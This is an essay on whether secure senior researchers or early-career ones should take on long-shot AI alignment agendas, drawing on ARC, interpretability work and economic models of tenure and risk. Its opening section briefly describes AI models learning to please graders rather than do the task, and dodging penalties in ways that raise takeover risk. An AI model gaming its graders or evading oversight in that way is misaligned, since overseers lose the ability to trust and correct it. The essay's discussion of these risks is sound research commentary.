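# Should senior or early-career researchers take the long shots in AI alignment?

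## What counts as a long shot in alignment, and who counts as senior?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who use them. Companies train today's systems with software that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, up to trillions of them, until the network's answers score well. These scores measure behaviour, so a model that has learned to do the task can score the same as one that has learned what its graders like. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, defines the goal as training models to be helpful and honest even though it is hard to know what they are "trying" to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its own team nearly the same goal on its *Alignment* page, adding "harmless".

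Most current research improves methods that already work to some degree. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to run it in 2026, sorts this research into three groups: influencing how models generalise from their training, blocking harmful behaviour through monitoring and control, and detecting misalignment. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he worries that these methods could all fail at about the same time. Penalties for bad behaviour, for example, may only teach a model to try harder to avoid the penalty. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent, where "break down" means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over.

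Researchers who want a firmer basis usually work within an agenda, which is a line of research with a shared problem, a method, and a theory of how success would help. ARC's agenda addresses the problem that nobody can explain why a trained network behaves as it does, so nobody can predict when that behaviour will stop. Its method is to search for "mechanistic explanations", which deduce a network's behaviour from its internal structure. The theory of success is that such explanations would let developers predict how a model will act in new situations and train against bad behaviour before it occurs.

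Some alignment agendas will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. There are common arguments for having people with secure jobs spend years on them, and for having people who are young or new do so instead. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "senior", which can mean several different things. "Long shot" also needs a careful definition.

### Odds, payoff and how late failure shows

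A long shot, also called a moonshot or risky bet, is a project that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it worked. Describing one properly means giving its odds of success, the size of its payoff, and how long it takes to tell that it has failed.

ARC's agenda is a useful example because Christiano has estimated its odds. He gives it about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Those odds depend on whether two claims are true. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, which he thinks is less than 50 percent likely, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was, so that a search process like the one that trains a network could also find the explanation.

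As for payoff, he thinks success would cut the risk of an AI takeover "by a lot", and that ARC's work over the next few years therefore lowers the risk by a couple of percent, say from 20 percent to 19.6. That looks small next to a 10 percent chance of something transformative. Two things shrink it. Success would reduce the risk without removing it, and some of the 10 percent would survive even if ARC stopped work tomorrow, since others might get there. With figures invented for illustration, suppose that ARC's work adds 4 points to the chance of success and that success halves the risk:

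0.04 × 0.5 × 20% = 0.4 percentage points

That happens to match his example, although his own estimate also counts some smaller routes to impact. A project like this can be a good bet for the world and a bad one for the researcher, because it gains the world 0.4 points on average but fails nine times out of ten.

How bad it is for a long shot to fail depends heavily on when the failure shows. Christiano expects that if ARC is wrong, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is now pursuing a specific claim that experiments can refute. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the group's answers in 2026 were bolder and more falsifiable than those of 2025, which is good for "either succeeding or failing faster". So researchers can partly control how soon a failure shows by stating their bet more precisely.

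Mathematical guarantees for AI behaviour are a slower kind of long shot. Testing shows that a system behaved well in the cases tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes covering the remaining cases with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings affect each other. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or a bound on the probability that it does. For a neural network that controls a power grid, the world model would cover demand, lines and weather, the specification might cap the yearly chance of a blackout, and the verifier would have to show that the network keeps the chance under that cap.

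The guarantee covers only the effects that the modellers include in the world model. Including every important effect is hard for a grid, and for a general assistant that talks to millions of people it seems to require a usable mathematical model of people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a broad survey of open research problems, describes verifiable world models as "challenging to construct", and it allows for a more modest version in which guarantees cover only some modules of a system. Partial results like these matter to anyone deciding whether to join, because a researcher would still have them if the full goal proved out of reach.

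Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work of this kind since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme director's revised plan, Ammann (2026) reports two changes. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building verification tools. International agreement on gatekeepers also began to seem less likely, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient. Neither change came from a failed proof. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects other people to produce the most consequential applications after that. Someone who joined in 2024 to work on the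 original idea could reach the end of the programme without learning whether it was right.

Fully reverse-engineering a neural network is the other standard example of a long shot. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computations a trained network performs, and researchers in its ambitious branch want a complete account. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares the benefit to what programmers gain by switching from print statements to a debugger. Researchers who know why a safety method works can expect it to keep working, or at least get warning before it fails. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible".

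Results on very small networks suggest that the odds are long. In January 2026 ARC's *AlgZoo* released a set of tiny models that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied seriously has 432 parameters and gets the answer right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what five of its sixteen internal neurons do, but could not use this to produce an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

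In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published a much more optimistic report, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Its working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. This conflicts with ARC's finding less than it seems to, because the two use different standards. Cammarata's standard is whether a person can make sense of a neuron, while ARC's is whether an explanation lets someone deduce how well the whole network performs. A good label for every neuron would not by itself meet ARC's standard. If Cammarata's result holds up, it improves the odds of a full account but doesn't show that one is near.

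It can be hard to tell whether a bet on fully reverse-engineering AI models has failed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that split a model's internal activity into components a person might be able to read. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team judged that the first six months had taught it little about whether the method could do what it hoped. The technical scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough. The team has since given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal, while granting that it might work with more time. Anthropic's interpretability team also had full understanding as its main long-term aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to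 18 months.

Gao disagrees about the feedback. He thinks the ambitious branch can measure its progress quite well, for instance by deleting everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the model still performs. He also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. That result is clear, but it doesn't show whether a method is a third of the way there or making no progress. On current evidence, there is no date by which it would be clear that full reverse-engineering had failed, and people who leave it do so on judgement.

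### Five things that "senior" can mean

Biological age is how old someone is. Career age is the number of years since a researcher's first publication or, in some studies, since the PhD. Job security is how likely a researcher is to keep a post and an income after a project fails. Standing is how much weight colleagues in a field give to someone's opinion, which that person could lose by being publicly wrong. Time in the field is how long someone has worked in this particular field, so a newcomer can be any age.

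In an old discipline the five tend to rise together, so the word "senior" can cover all of them. Alignment is a young field that recruits from other sciences, so a researcher can easily be high on some and low on others. Hanne Brandt and Dov Lerner are invented examples. Brandt is a tenured physicist who moved into alignment last year. Lerner began working on alignment as a student, at 20, and is now 28.

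| | Hanne Brandt | Dov Lerner |
|---|---|---|
| Biological age | 56 | 28 |
| Career age | 30 years | 6 years |
| Job security | Tenured chair | Grant with ten months left |
| Standing | High in physics, almost none in alignment | High in alignment, none elsewhere |
| Time in alignment | 1 year | 8 years |

A fund for early-career researchers, those with a career age of up to about ten years and no permanent post, would accept Lerner and turn Brandt away. A workshop that wanted people new to alignment should do the reverse. Brandt is senior by the usual test of a long record and a secure post, but in a meeting about alignment she may well defer to Lerner, who knows which ideas people tried in 2021 and why they dropped them.

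### The two arguments

The argument from security is that long shots should go to the people whom failure hurts least, since the world gains as much from a success whoever achieves it. A long shot will most likely produce little. If Lerner spends three years on one and it fails, he has to apply for his next grant with a thin record, and he may have to leave research. If Brandt's fails, she keeps her salary and her office.

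Of the factors in the table, this argument depends only on job security. Age and career age matter only because older researchers more often hold permanent posts. The argument is also stronger when failure takes longer to show. Lerner's ten months might be just long enough for a bet like ARC's, which could give a clear negative result within the year and leave him something definite to write up. They would not be long enough for one like ARIA's, and it is hard to say how long a grant full reverse-engineering would need.

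Even so, a secure post gives only partial protection. Giddings (2008) points out in *On the Process of Becoming a Great Scientist* that going against the trend puts a scientist's funding at risk, and that the pressure to conform is greatest for those with a laboratory to support and "mouths to feed". Tenure covers Brandt's own salary, but if she hires six people to work on a long shot and the money stops, those six bear the consequences. The argument therefore works best for a secure person who works alone or with other secure people, whatever models of risk-taking predict about how such a person will use the freedom.

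Giddings is mainly a source for the opposite view, the argument from newness. In her account, big discoveries often begin when somebody notices an oddity and refuses to let it go, and outsiders notice oddities that people who have spent years in a field no longer see. Outsiders also have little reputation at stake and no party line to follow, so they risk little by promoting a strange idea. Her example is Einstein, who did his best work as an unknown patent clerk and had become an eminent professor by the time his creative powers were supposed to have faded.

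This is two claims, and they rest on different rows of the table. Seeing what insiders miss depends on time spent in the field, while having less reputation to lose depends on standing. Neither requires youth, and Giddings doubts that biology explains much of the decline in creativity with age. Her remedy is to enter an entirely new field from time to time, which a 56-year-old can do. Her evidence is thin because she argues from observation and anecdote, and Einstein's age, post and fame all changed over the same years, so his case can't separate their effects. But her account of what the argument requires is more careful than the popular version about brilliant young people.

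Under both arguments, whoever has least to lose should take the risk, but one is about losing income and the other about losing reputation. A story Giddings tells about herself shows that these can conflict in a single person. As a graduate student around 1996, she thought of a way to read DNA sequences that closely resembled a technique later in wide use. She had no reputation to protect, so she risked little by having the idea. That didn't help her keep going when a mentor dismissed it, and she went back to her "safe" work.

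Both arguments support choosing Brandt, who has a secure income, fresh eyes and no reputation in alignment to damage. Neither supports choosing Lerner, although at 28 he is close to the person many people imagine when they say that the young should take the risks. The two arguments conflict for other people. A tenured professor with twenty years in alignment can afford to lose three years of income-producing work, but everything she has already published makes it harder for her to accept an unfamiliar idea. A 23-year-old who arrived last spring on a three-month fellowship has no earlier work to defend, but might not get a second job in the field if the project fails.

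## Why might a secure job make a researcher take more risk?

Two invented projects illustrate the argument from security. The safe project succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a success is worth 1 to the field. The long shot succeeds 5 percent of the time, and a success is worth 30. On average, the safe project is worth 0.9 to the field and the long shot is worth 1.5, so the field should want somebody to take the long shot.

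The researcher's job is also at stake. Suppose that keeping it is worth 10 on the same scale, and that the researcher also gets credit equal to the value of the project's results. Dov Lerner, whose grant is running out, keeps his job only if his project succeeds. Hanne Brandt has tenure and keeps her chair whatever happens. Ines Duarte, another invented researcher, works at a laboratory that keeps very few of its junior staff. An ordinary success would not save her job, but a breakthrough would.

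Lerner gets 0.9 × (10 + 1) = 9.9 on average from the safe project and 0.05 × (10 + 30) = 2.0 from the long shot. The table shows the same calculations for the other two, and how valuable a success would have to be for each of them to prefer a project with a 5 percent chance.

| | Safe project | Long shot | Prefers a 5% chance if success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field | 0.9 | 1.5 | 18 |
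| Lerner (needs any success to stay) | 9.9 | 2.0 | 188 |
| Brandt (tenured) | 10.9 | 11.5 | 18 |
| Duarte (needs a breakthrough to stay) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 8 |

Tenure guarantees Brandt the 10 whether or not her project succeeds, so she weighs only what the field weighs, and her threshold is the same as the field's. This doesn't require any special taste for risk. Lerner would turn down a 5 percent chance at something worth 150 safe successes, and he would be right to, given what he would lose by failing.

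Duarte makes the opposite mistake. She has almost nothing to lose, much like the "nobody" Giddings describes, so she will take a 5 percent chance at a prize worth only 10 or 15, even though the safe project would be better for the field. Insecure jobs can therefore make junior researchers too cautious or too reckless, depending on how high the bar is.

Partial security does surprisingly little to make a long shot worthwhile. Suppose that Lerner's employer promises to keep him even if he fails, but he isn't sure he can believe it. The long shot fails 85 percentage points more often than the safe project, so each 1 percent chance of a broken promise lowers its expected value by 0.085 relative to the safe project. The long shot offers him only 0.6 in extra credit, so he should take it only if he is at least 93 percent sure that the promise will hold. That is a demanding standard for sponsors,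 the senior researchers who protect and advise a junior person working on a long shot.

Brandt also gains little from the long shot, just 0.6 on a base of about 11, and only because her credit for a breakthrough matches its full value. If a discovery worth 30 to the field earned her credit of 15, she would get 10.75 from the long shot and choose the safe project. Tenure makes failure less harmful to her, but she still needs another reason to take the risk.

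Prizes and fame may explain some of the extra risk-taking. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a 2013 analysis of articles in biomedicine and chemistry, found that scientists pass up most opportunities for high-risk work but still take more risk than they would if they cared only about citations and a stable career. Prize winners used unusual strategies more often than typical authors did. That fits the example, but prizes go to people whose gambles paid off, so the pattern can't show that the gambles were good.

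### Why one failure can cost so much

The example assumes that Lerner loses his post if he fails. Economists explain why he might with models of career concerns, in which people consider how their work will look to future employers. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied a worker whose ability nobody knows at first, including the worker. Employers learn about it from results and set each year's wage by what they expect the worker to produce. No contract ties pay to results, but a good result today still raises later wages. The worker therefore tries to influence what employers learn, and doing so may or may not serve the current employer.

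Early results have the most effect on employers' estimate of a researcher's ability. Suppose a single result is as informative as everything employers believed at the start. The first result then gets half the weight in their new estimate, while the tenth gets only one-eleventh. (Holmstrom's version assumes that ability and luck follow normal distributions. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) fixed some errors in the mathematics, which left the results qualitatively the same.) In this model, a long record protects a researcher even without tenure, because one bad project hardly changes the estimate.

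How much a failure should count against a researcher also depends on whether observers know what the researcher attempted. Suppose half of young researchers are strong and half are ordinary. Strong ones succeed at 97 percent of safe projects and 8 percent of long shots, while ordinary ones succeed at 83 percent and 2 percent. These rates average to the 90 and 5 percent in the original example. Before seeing any results, a hiring committee gives Lerner a 50 percent chance of being strong.

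- If he fails at the safe project, the committee should lower that to 15 percent.
- If he fails at the long shot, it should lower it only to 48 percent, since nearly everyone fails at long shots.
- If he succeeds at the long shot, it should raise it to 80 percent.

A committee that understood the odds would barely mark Lerner down for failing at a long shot. Failure hurts him when the committee sees a year without results and assumes he spent it on ordinary work. Where observers can see the choice, career concerns may even push people towards too much risk. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* models a manager choosing between an established market with a known return and an untested one, where success depends partly on her talent. She invests too much in the untested market, even when she privately knows how able she is.

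Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain why it wouldn't be enough for committees to look harder at what people tried. In their model, a scientist chooses how much risk to take and how hard to work, but the scientific community sees only the resulting publications. A failure may mean that someone took a bold risk or did very little. If the community rewarded failure as well as success, nobody would have a reason to work hard. So it rewards publishable results more, which discourages long shots.

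The community could cancel this out by rewarding the greatest discoveries very generously. But that would make scientific careers something like a lottery, and scientists, who largely set their own rules through hiring norms and tenure standards, prefer to split rewards more evenly. In one of Gross and Bergstrom's numerical examples, the rewards that scientists choose for themselves yield about 0.203 units of scientific value per person. A planner who put output first could have got 0.25, but the scientists would have been worse off. The more even split also shrinks Brandt's thin margin, because it lowers the credit for a breakthrough relative to the credit for a safe success.

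If the community could see how hard researchers worked, it could pay everyone who worked hard the same amount regardless of results. Researchers would then take the most productive level of risk, even if the community couldn't see how much risk they took. But scientists don't want that kind of supervision. "I don't want anybody looking over my shoulder and counting face time," Bergstrom says in FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article from a foundation that funds research on basic questions in physics.

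In an alignment organisation of ten people, though, the director knows whether Lerner spent the year working and, if he did, can keep him on after a failure. But if he applies elsewhere, the next employer has only his record to judge him by. Gross and Bergstrom also assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single study. Someone who can run a long shot alongside safer work faces an easier choice than Lerner does.

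Tenure doesn't stop people from caring how clever they look. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on a project and wants to look like a fast learner. Fast learners have good reason to act on new information, so at first the manager overreacts to it. Later the manager becomes too conservative, since a sharp change of course would suggest that the earlier decisions were poor.

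Prendergast and Stole get this result purely from learning about competence, without assuming any dislike of risk, so a permanent contract wouldn't remove it. Despite its title, "Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers" tracks time on a project rather than age. Brandt, who has spent a year in alignment, is closer to the youngster, while Lerner, with eight years of decisions that colleagues can look back on, is closer to the old-timer.

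### What to pay someone who explores

An employer who wants bold work has to do more than forgive failure. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) studies how to pay a worker who can either repeat a method with a known chance of success or try a new one whose chance is unknown. The new method seems less likely to succeed at first, but one success would make it seem more likely to succeed than the old one. The sensible way to explore is to try the new method once, keep it if it succeeds, and go back to the old one if it fails.

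In an invented example, the old method works 50 percent of the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 70 percent. Over two periods, the new method is worth trying first if its initial chance is at least 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.7 − 0.5), or about 42 percent. The worker accepts a chance of success up to 8 percentage points lower in the first period to learn which method to use in the second.

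In Manso's model, the employer sees a worker's results but not the method used. Ordinary performance pay then discourages exploration, because a bonus for early success leads the worker to go back to the old method. The best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing extra for an early success, but it does pay for a success that follows a failure and for two successes in a row. When the new method is risky enough, the employer should also pay for an early failure, because failure is the best available sign that the worker tried something new.

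The long shot here easily meets that condition. Failure is nine and a half times as likely for someone who attempts it (95 percent) as for someone who does the safe project (10 percent). Two successes in a row happen at most 5 percent of the time on the long shot, against 81 percent on the safe project, so the employer would learn very little about who had attempted the long shot by waiting for them. A worker who did nothing would also fail, so the contract also has to reserve a large reward for long-run success. Manso notes that the result could change if a new method can produce one very big success early on. The employer might then reward that success directly, though with a 5 percent chance of success it would rarely do so.

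The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but it also discourages trying anything new. When workers are mainly tempted to play safe, Manso finds that an employer should commit to keeping them after an early failure, even if dismissal would by then be cheaper. His examples include academic tenure and the years before it during which a university can't dismiss a junior professor. Replacing that commitment with a string of short contracts makes exploration more expensive for the employer, and it won't get anyone to try a new method that demands much more effort than the old one. Lerner, with ten months left on his grant, is in much the same position as a worker on a short contract.

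Manso also finds that a worker who explores needs timely feedback, because the whole benefit of a trial is learning whether to carry on. This is a problem for long shots like full reverse-engineering, which have no clear point of failure. Even an employer that tolerates failure has no basis for deciding whether to continue such a project.

Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory with a task in which people could either refine a known business strategy or look for a new one. People who were not penalized for early failure and were rewarded for later success explored more, and were more likely to discover a novel strategy, than people on standard performance pay. Ederer and Manso also report that they innovated more than people on a fixed wage, which protects people completely from failure but doesn't reward success.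 A laboratory task is very different from three years of research, but the result supports the point about Brandt's thin margin and suggests that tenure would not be enough if it worked like a fixed wage.

In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use data on careers to show that tenure is followed by more novel work.

### Trying a new direction as an investment

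So far we have treated a long shot as a single bet that yields results once or not at all. A new research direction can also yield results every year for the rest of a researcher's career, in which case the number of years left matters a great deal.

Suppose that a researcher doing ordinary work produces 0.9 a year. Trying a new direction takes one year, which produces nothing, so the trial costs 0.9. There is a 5 percent chance that the direction works, in which case the researcher produces 4 a year from then on. Otherwise the researcher goes back to 0.9. The average gain for each remaining year is

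0.05 × (4 − 0.9) = 0.155

and the trial pays for itself after 0.9 ÷ 0.155 = 5.8 years. Somebody with six or more years left to use the direction should try it, and somebody with five should not. If everyone retires at 70, Lerner has 41 years after his trial and stands to gain about 6.4 for his 0.9. Brandt at 56 has 13 years and gains about 2.0. A colleague aged 65 has four years and would lose by trying. Manso makes the same point in general terms: the longer someone can use what a trial teaches, the more it is worth giving up to run it.

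On these figures, younger researchers have the most to gain from a long shot, but most older ones should try as well. That changes when failure takes longer to show. If it takes three years to learn whether the direction works, the loss from trying is 2.7, and making it up takes more than 17 years. Lerner would still have 39 years left, but Brandt would have only 11 and should not try it. The model therefore supports the argument from security for quick long shots, which Brandt should be willing to try, but contradicts it for slow ones, where a secure post seemed most useful.

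At 28, Lerner has 41 years ahead of him but no secure job, and those years only help him if he gets to use them. If he would lose his post after a year without results, he stands to lose far more than 0.9, so he chooses the safe project, as in the first example.

Some careers follow the pattern the investment model predicts. In *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, Horlings and Gurney (2012) traced the publications of 43 condensed-matter physicists. As postdocs, the physicists entered several problem areas and dropped the ones that yielded little, while as professors they had much more stable portfolios and led the work of students and postdocs. The sample is small and covers one specialty, and entering several established areas is less risky than betting on one that will probably fail.

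A much larger study suggests that exploring is worthwhile mainly for people who then narrow their focus. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied bursts of high-impact work in the careers of 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors. For the scientists, they measured impact by citations over ten years and grouped each person's papers into topics by the references the papers shared. They then scored how widely each person's work was spread across topics, so that six papers on one topic would score 0 and six on different topics would score 1.

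The scientists spread their work more widely just before a hot streak, and concentrated it more once the streak began, than they did around randomly chosen dates in the same careers. The chemist John Fenn's score for how widely he spread his work was 0.55 before his streak, when he worked on many topics, and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, a technique for weighing large molecules that won him a Nobel Prize in 2002. His streak came late in his career.

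A period of exploring that did not lead into a period of focus coincided with the start of a hot streak less often than chance would predict, as did a period of focus with no exploring before it. For scientists who explored and then focused, the chance of a streak starting was 19.2 percent higher than the baseline in relative terms, so a baseline of 10 percent would rise to about 12 percent. Liu and colleagues call the overall effect modest. Scientists also tended to work in smaller teams before a streak and larger ones during it, and the topic they settled on was usually not the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had explored.

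If the pattern is causal, a contract that ends just as the exploring does would cut off the period when the exploring leads to results. The study is correlational, so it can't show that the pattern is causal. It also includes only people with careers long enough to analyse, so it leaves out anyone who explored, found nothing and had to leave research. Lerner has the most reason to worry about joining that group.

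### The field's horizon and the researcher's

A researcher who finds a better direction can use it until retirement, and many others in the field can use it at the same time and afterward. Manso observes that a team should give up more early output than a lone worker, because everyone benefits if one member finds something better.

Suppose that ten people could adopt the new direction and use it for 20 years. The expected gain is 0.155 × 10 × 20 = 31, while the year spent on the attempt would otherwise have produced 0.9. The 65-year-old with four years left should therefore make the attempt for the field's sake, even though it lowers her own expected output. It makes no difference to the field whether she or Lerner does it, since either would lose a year's work worth 0.9 and others will carry on the work. The investment model predicts that young researchers will volunteer, but it doesn't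 show that they are the right people to send. Age would matter to the field only if the finder could use the direction much better than anyone who learned it second-hand.

By the same arithmetic, everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to do the trial. If a colleague will do it, Lerner can keep producing his 0.9 and copy the result. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, argue on these grounds against the common presumption that scientists do best when left alone. Credit for being first reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, especially if the credit is smaller than the benefit to everybody else.

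Short horizons make this worse. If all ten people have three-year contracts and each counts only the years of the current contract, a trial year leaves two years to use the result. Those two years are worth 0.31 on average, so nobody tries. Each decision is reasonable, but the field passes up an expected gain of 31 to save 0.9.

A field can become cautious without anyone making these calculations. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates laboratories that compete over 1,000 rounds, with more successful approaches spreading through the community. Across 1,000 runs for each setting, selection favoured risk-taking more often as the payoff for risky successes rose. The obvious remedy is to reward those successes more, but the paper raises the practical question of how to identify high-risk work in the first place.

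Longer contracts can fix a horizon that is short because of how people are employed, but in alignment the horizon may be short for everyone regardless. If AI makes human researchers obsolete in five years, Lerner's 41 years shrink to four, the same as the 65-year-old's. Neither would gain from a one-year trial on their own output, since four years are worth only 0.62. The field would still gain if ten people could adopt the result, because the trial would then be worth 6.2. Even then, a three-year trial would barely be worthwhile, at 3.1 against 2.7 given up, and a four-year trial would not be, at 1.55 against 3.6. With five years left, youth gives no advantage in time, and the field should care much more about how quickly a long shot can fail.

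## Do researchers take more risk once their jobs are secure?

A new professor in the United States usually spends several years on probation and then either gets tenure, which is a permanent post, or has to leave. If job security makes researchers bolder, as the models of career incentives suggest it can, the same professors should attempt riskier work after tenure than before.

Tripodi and colleagues ran the largest study of this and found more novel work after tenure. From the records of about 314,000 American professors, they selected 12,611 in 15 disciplines who were promoted from assistant to associate professor between 2012 and 2015, a step that usually brings tenure. They tracked each person's publications from five years before the promotion to five years after it. Everyone in this group got tenure, so the results leave out people who took risks early, failed and lost their posts.

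### What changes after tenure

Professors published more each year as the tenure decision approached, and their output peaked the year before it. Output then stayed near the peak in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science.

Tripodi and colleagues measured success by counting hit papers, defined as the 5 percent most cited in their subfield and year. Hits made up a smaller share of professors' papers after tenure than before, and the number of hits per year also generally fell.

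The share of novel papers, by contrast, rose over the eleven years, and a professor's most novel paper tended to come after tenure. A paper counts as novel if at least about a tenth of the journal pairs in its reference list are ones that scientists cite together less often than chance would predict. A neuroscience journal and a law review, for example, would make such a pair.

This measure is based on how unusual a paper's references are, which can differ from how risky the research is. A safe survey that draws on two distant fields would count as novel. ARC's agenda is a long shot, but one of its papers might not count as novel if it cited only mathematics and machine learning.

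Tripodi and colleagues also grouped each professor's papers into topics. In the five years after tenure, about two thirds of professors started at least one new topic and about a third dropped one. Almost all kept at least one old topic. Researchers without tenure may start new topics just as often, but there is no matching figure for them.

Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic, papers written before tenure on topics the professor later kept had the highest hit rate. Papers that continued those topics after tenure did much worse, and papers on new topics fell in between. The new-topic papers were also more novel. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that the old topics were running out of good results. That may be right, but the comparison overstates how well new topics do, because the 5,000 don't include professors who spent three years on a new direction and published nothing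 from it.

### Did tenure cause the change?

The case for tenure as a cause is strong for the amount that professors publish. The bend in output comes at tenure whether a professor gets it six years after the PhD or fourteen, so it doesn't simply reflect career age. Tripodi and colleagues also compared the professors with four other groups:

- people with PhDs from the same year and subfield who had not received tenure by the end of the study, with about 1,500 people on each side;
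- people with similar American PhDs who moved to Britain, Germany or France;
- people with similar PhDs who worked for US government agencies, including national laboratories;
- staff at two large research universities whose posts could not lead to tenure.

Output changed smoothly in all four groups, with no bend like the one at tenure.

The evidence for a tenure effect is much weaker for novelty, which rose gradually with "no obvious sharp break at tenure". Across some 400,000 papers, the same professor was about 1.6 percentage points more likely to produce a novel paper after tenure than before. When Tripodi and colleagues compared only papers in the same journal, the difference shrank to 0.7 points, so much of the change coincided with publishing in different journals. A steady upward trend would produce a difference like this even if tenure had no effect.

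Publication delays might make a sudden change in ambition after tenure look gradual, because a project started the week after tenure could take two or three years to reach a journal, and some projects take longer than others. Delays can't explain a rise that began before tenure, though. Researchers may also cite more widely as they gain experience and collaborators. The four comparison groups could be used to test this, but Tripodi and colleagues report novelty only for the tenured professors, so scientists at national laboratories may drift towards unusual work just as fast.

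The paper calls its results on novelty correlational. Tripodi was less careful in Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, where he said the results show that "tenure allows scientists to take more risks". The results are consistent with his claim, but a 1.6-point rise with no visible break would be a small effect even if tenure caused all of it.

### Worse work or riskier work?

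The fall in hits could mean that tenured professors do weaker work, or that they take on harder problems and fail more often. It could also happen if neither their ability nor their choice of problems changed. Suppose every paper by every researcher has a 10 percent chance of becoming a hit, and researchers get tenure only if at least one of their first ten papers is a hit. About 15 percent of the early papers by those who get tenure will be hits, because the rule removes everyone who had no early hits. After tenure, their rate will go back to 10 percent.

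Bolder work can also lower the share of a researcher's projects that become top-10-percent papers. Suppose that a safe project has a 15 percent chance of reaching the top 10 percent of papers and a 1 percent chance of reaching the top 1 percent. A long shot has a 5 percent chance of reaching the top 1 percent and otherwise misses the top 10 percent. If a professor with only safe projects replaces a third of them with long shots, the share that reach the top 10 percent falls from 15 to about 12 percent, while the share that reach the top 1 percent rises from 1 to 2.3 percent.

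It therefore helps to look at the very best and very worst papers together. Bolder work should produce more of both, and more cautious work fewer. Weaker work should produce fewer of the best and more of the worst.

In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) followed 980 professors of economics and finance who had worked in leading American departments, from five years before tenure to ten years after. They called a paper a "home run" if it was among the 10 percent most cited of its year and a "bomb" if it was among the 10 percent least cited.

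| | First two years after tenure | Next eight years |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | Down about 30% | Down a further 15% |
| Home runs | Down about 30% | Down a further 35% |
| Bombs | | Up 35% |

Brogaard and colleagues attribute some of the early drop to luck running out, as in the example of the ten papers. Luck doesn't explain why the decline continued for another eight years. A paper published in the tenure year had a 20 percent chance of being a home run, compared with 15 percent for one published ten years later. The 333 professors who began their careers at ten elite universities followed the same pattern.

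Brogaard and colleagues conclude that economists take less risk after tenure. But caution should reduce both home runs (highly cited papers) and bombs (rarely cited ones), and while home runs fell, bombs increased. That pattern looks more like weaker work, or like bold work that failed. They looked for signs of failed risk-taking in several ways. Papers in the top 5 percent declined about as fast as those in the top 10 percent. The decline also appeared among older papers that had at least ten years to attract citations, so slow recognition doesn't seem to explain it. Professors also didn't work more often with new co-authors, or publish more often in new journals or subject areas, once the analysis allowed for their years in the profession.

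The last of these checks is weak because it sorts all of economics and finance into only twelve areas, so a labour economist who took up a completely new question about labour would not count as branching out. Neither study reports what happened to the top 1 percent of papers, where successful long shots should show up most clearly. Tripodi and colleagues have enough data to check this, with more than 400,000 papers.

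Tenured professors also have less time for research. *The national survey of academic researchers* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2026) covered 4,388 professors at about 150 American universities. Those with tenure spent roughly 5.5 fewer hours a week on research and raising money for it, and 3.7 more on administration, than those still waiting for a tenure decision. Brogaard and colleagues argue that busy professors would drop their least promising projects first, which should reduce the number of bombs. That assumes professors can tell early which projects those are. If they can't, they may spend less time on each paper, which would make some papers worse.

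Myers and colleagues also asked professors to rate the riskiness of their own research from 0 to 10, which avoids having to infer risk from citations. The average was 4.3. The three strong predictors they single out are the share of time spent raising money, willingness to take risks in private life, and a preference for generating hypotheses over testing them. Tenure is not one of the three. The survey captures a single point in time, and professors may mean different things by risk. Someone whose salary depends on grants, for example, may be rating the chance of losing the money. Still, if tenure made a large difference to how much risk people think they are taking, it would probably be on that list.

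### Keeping the laboratory open after a failure

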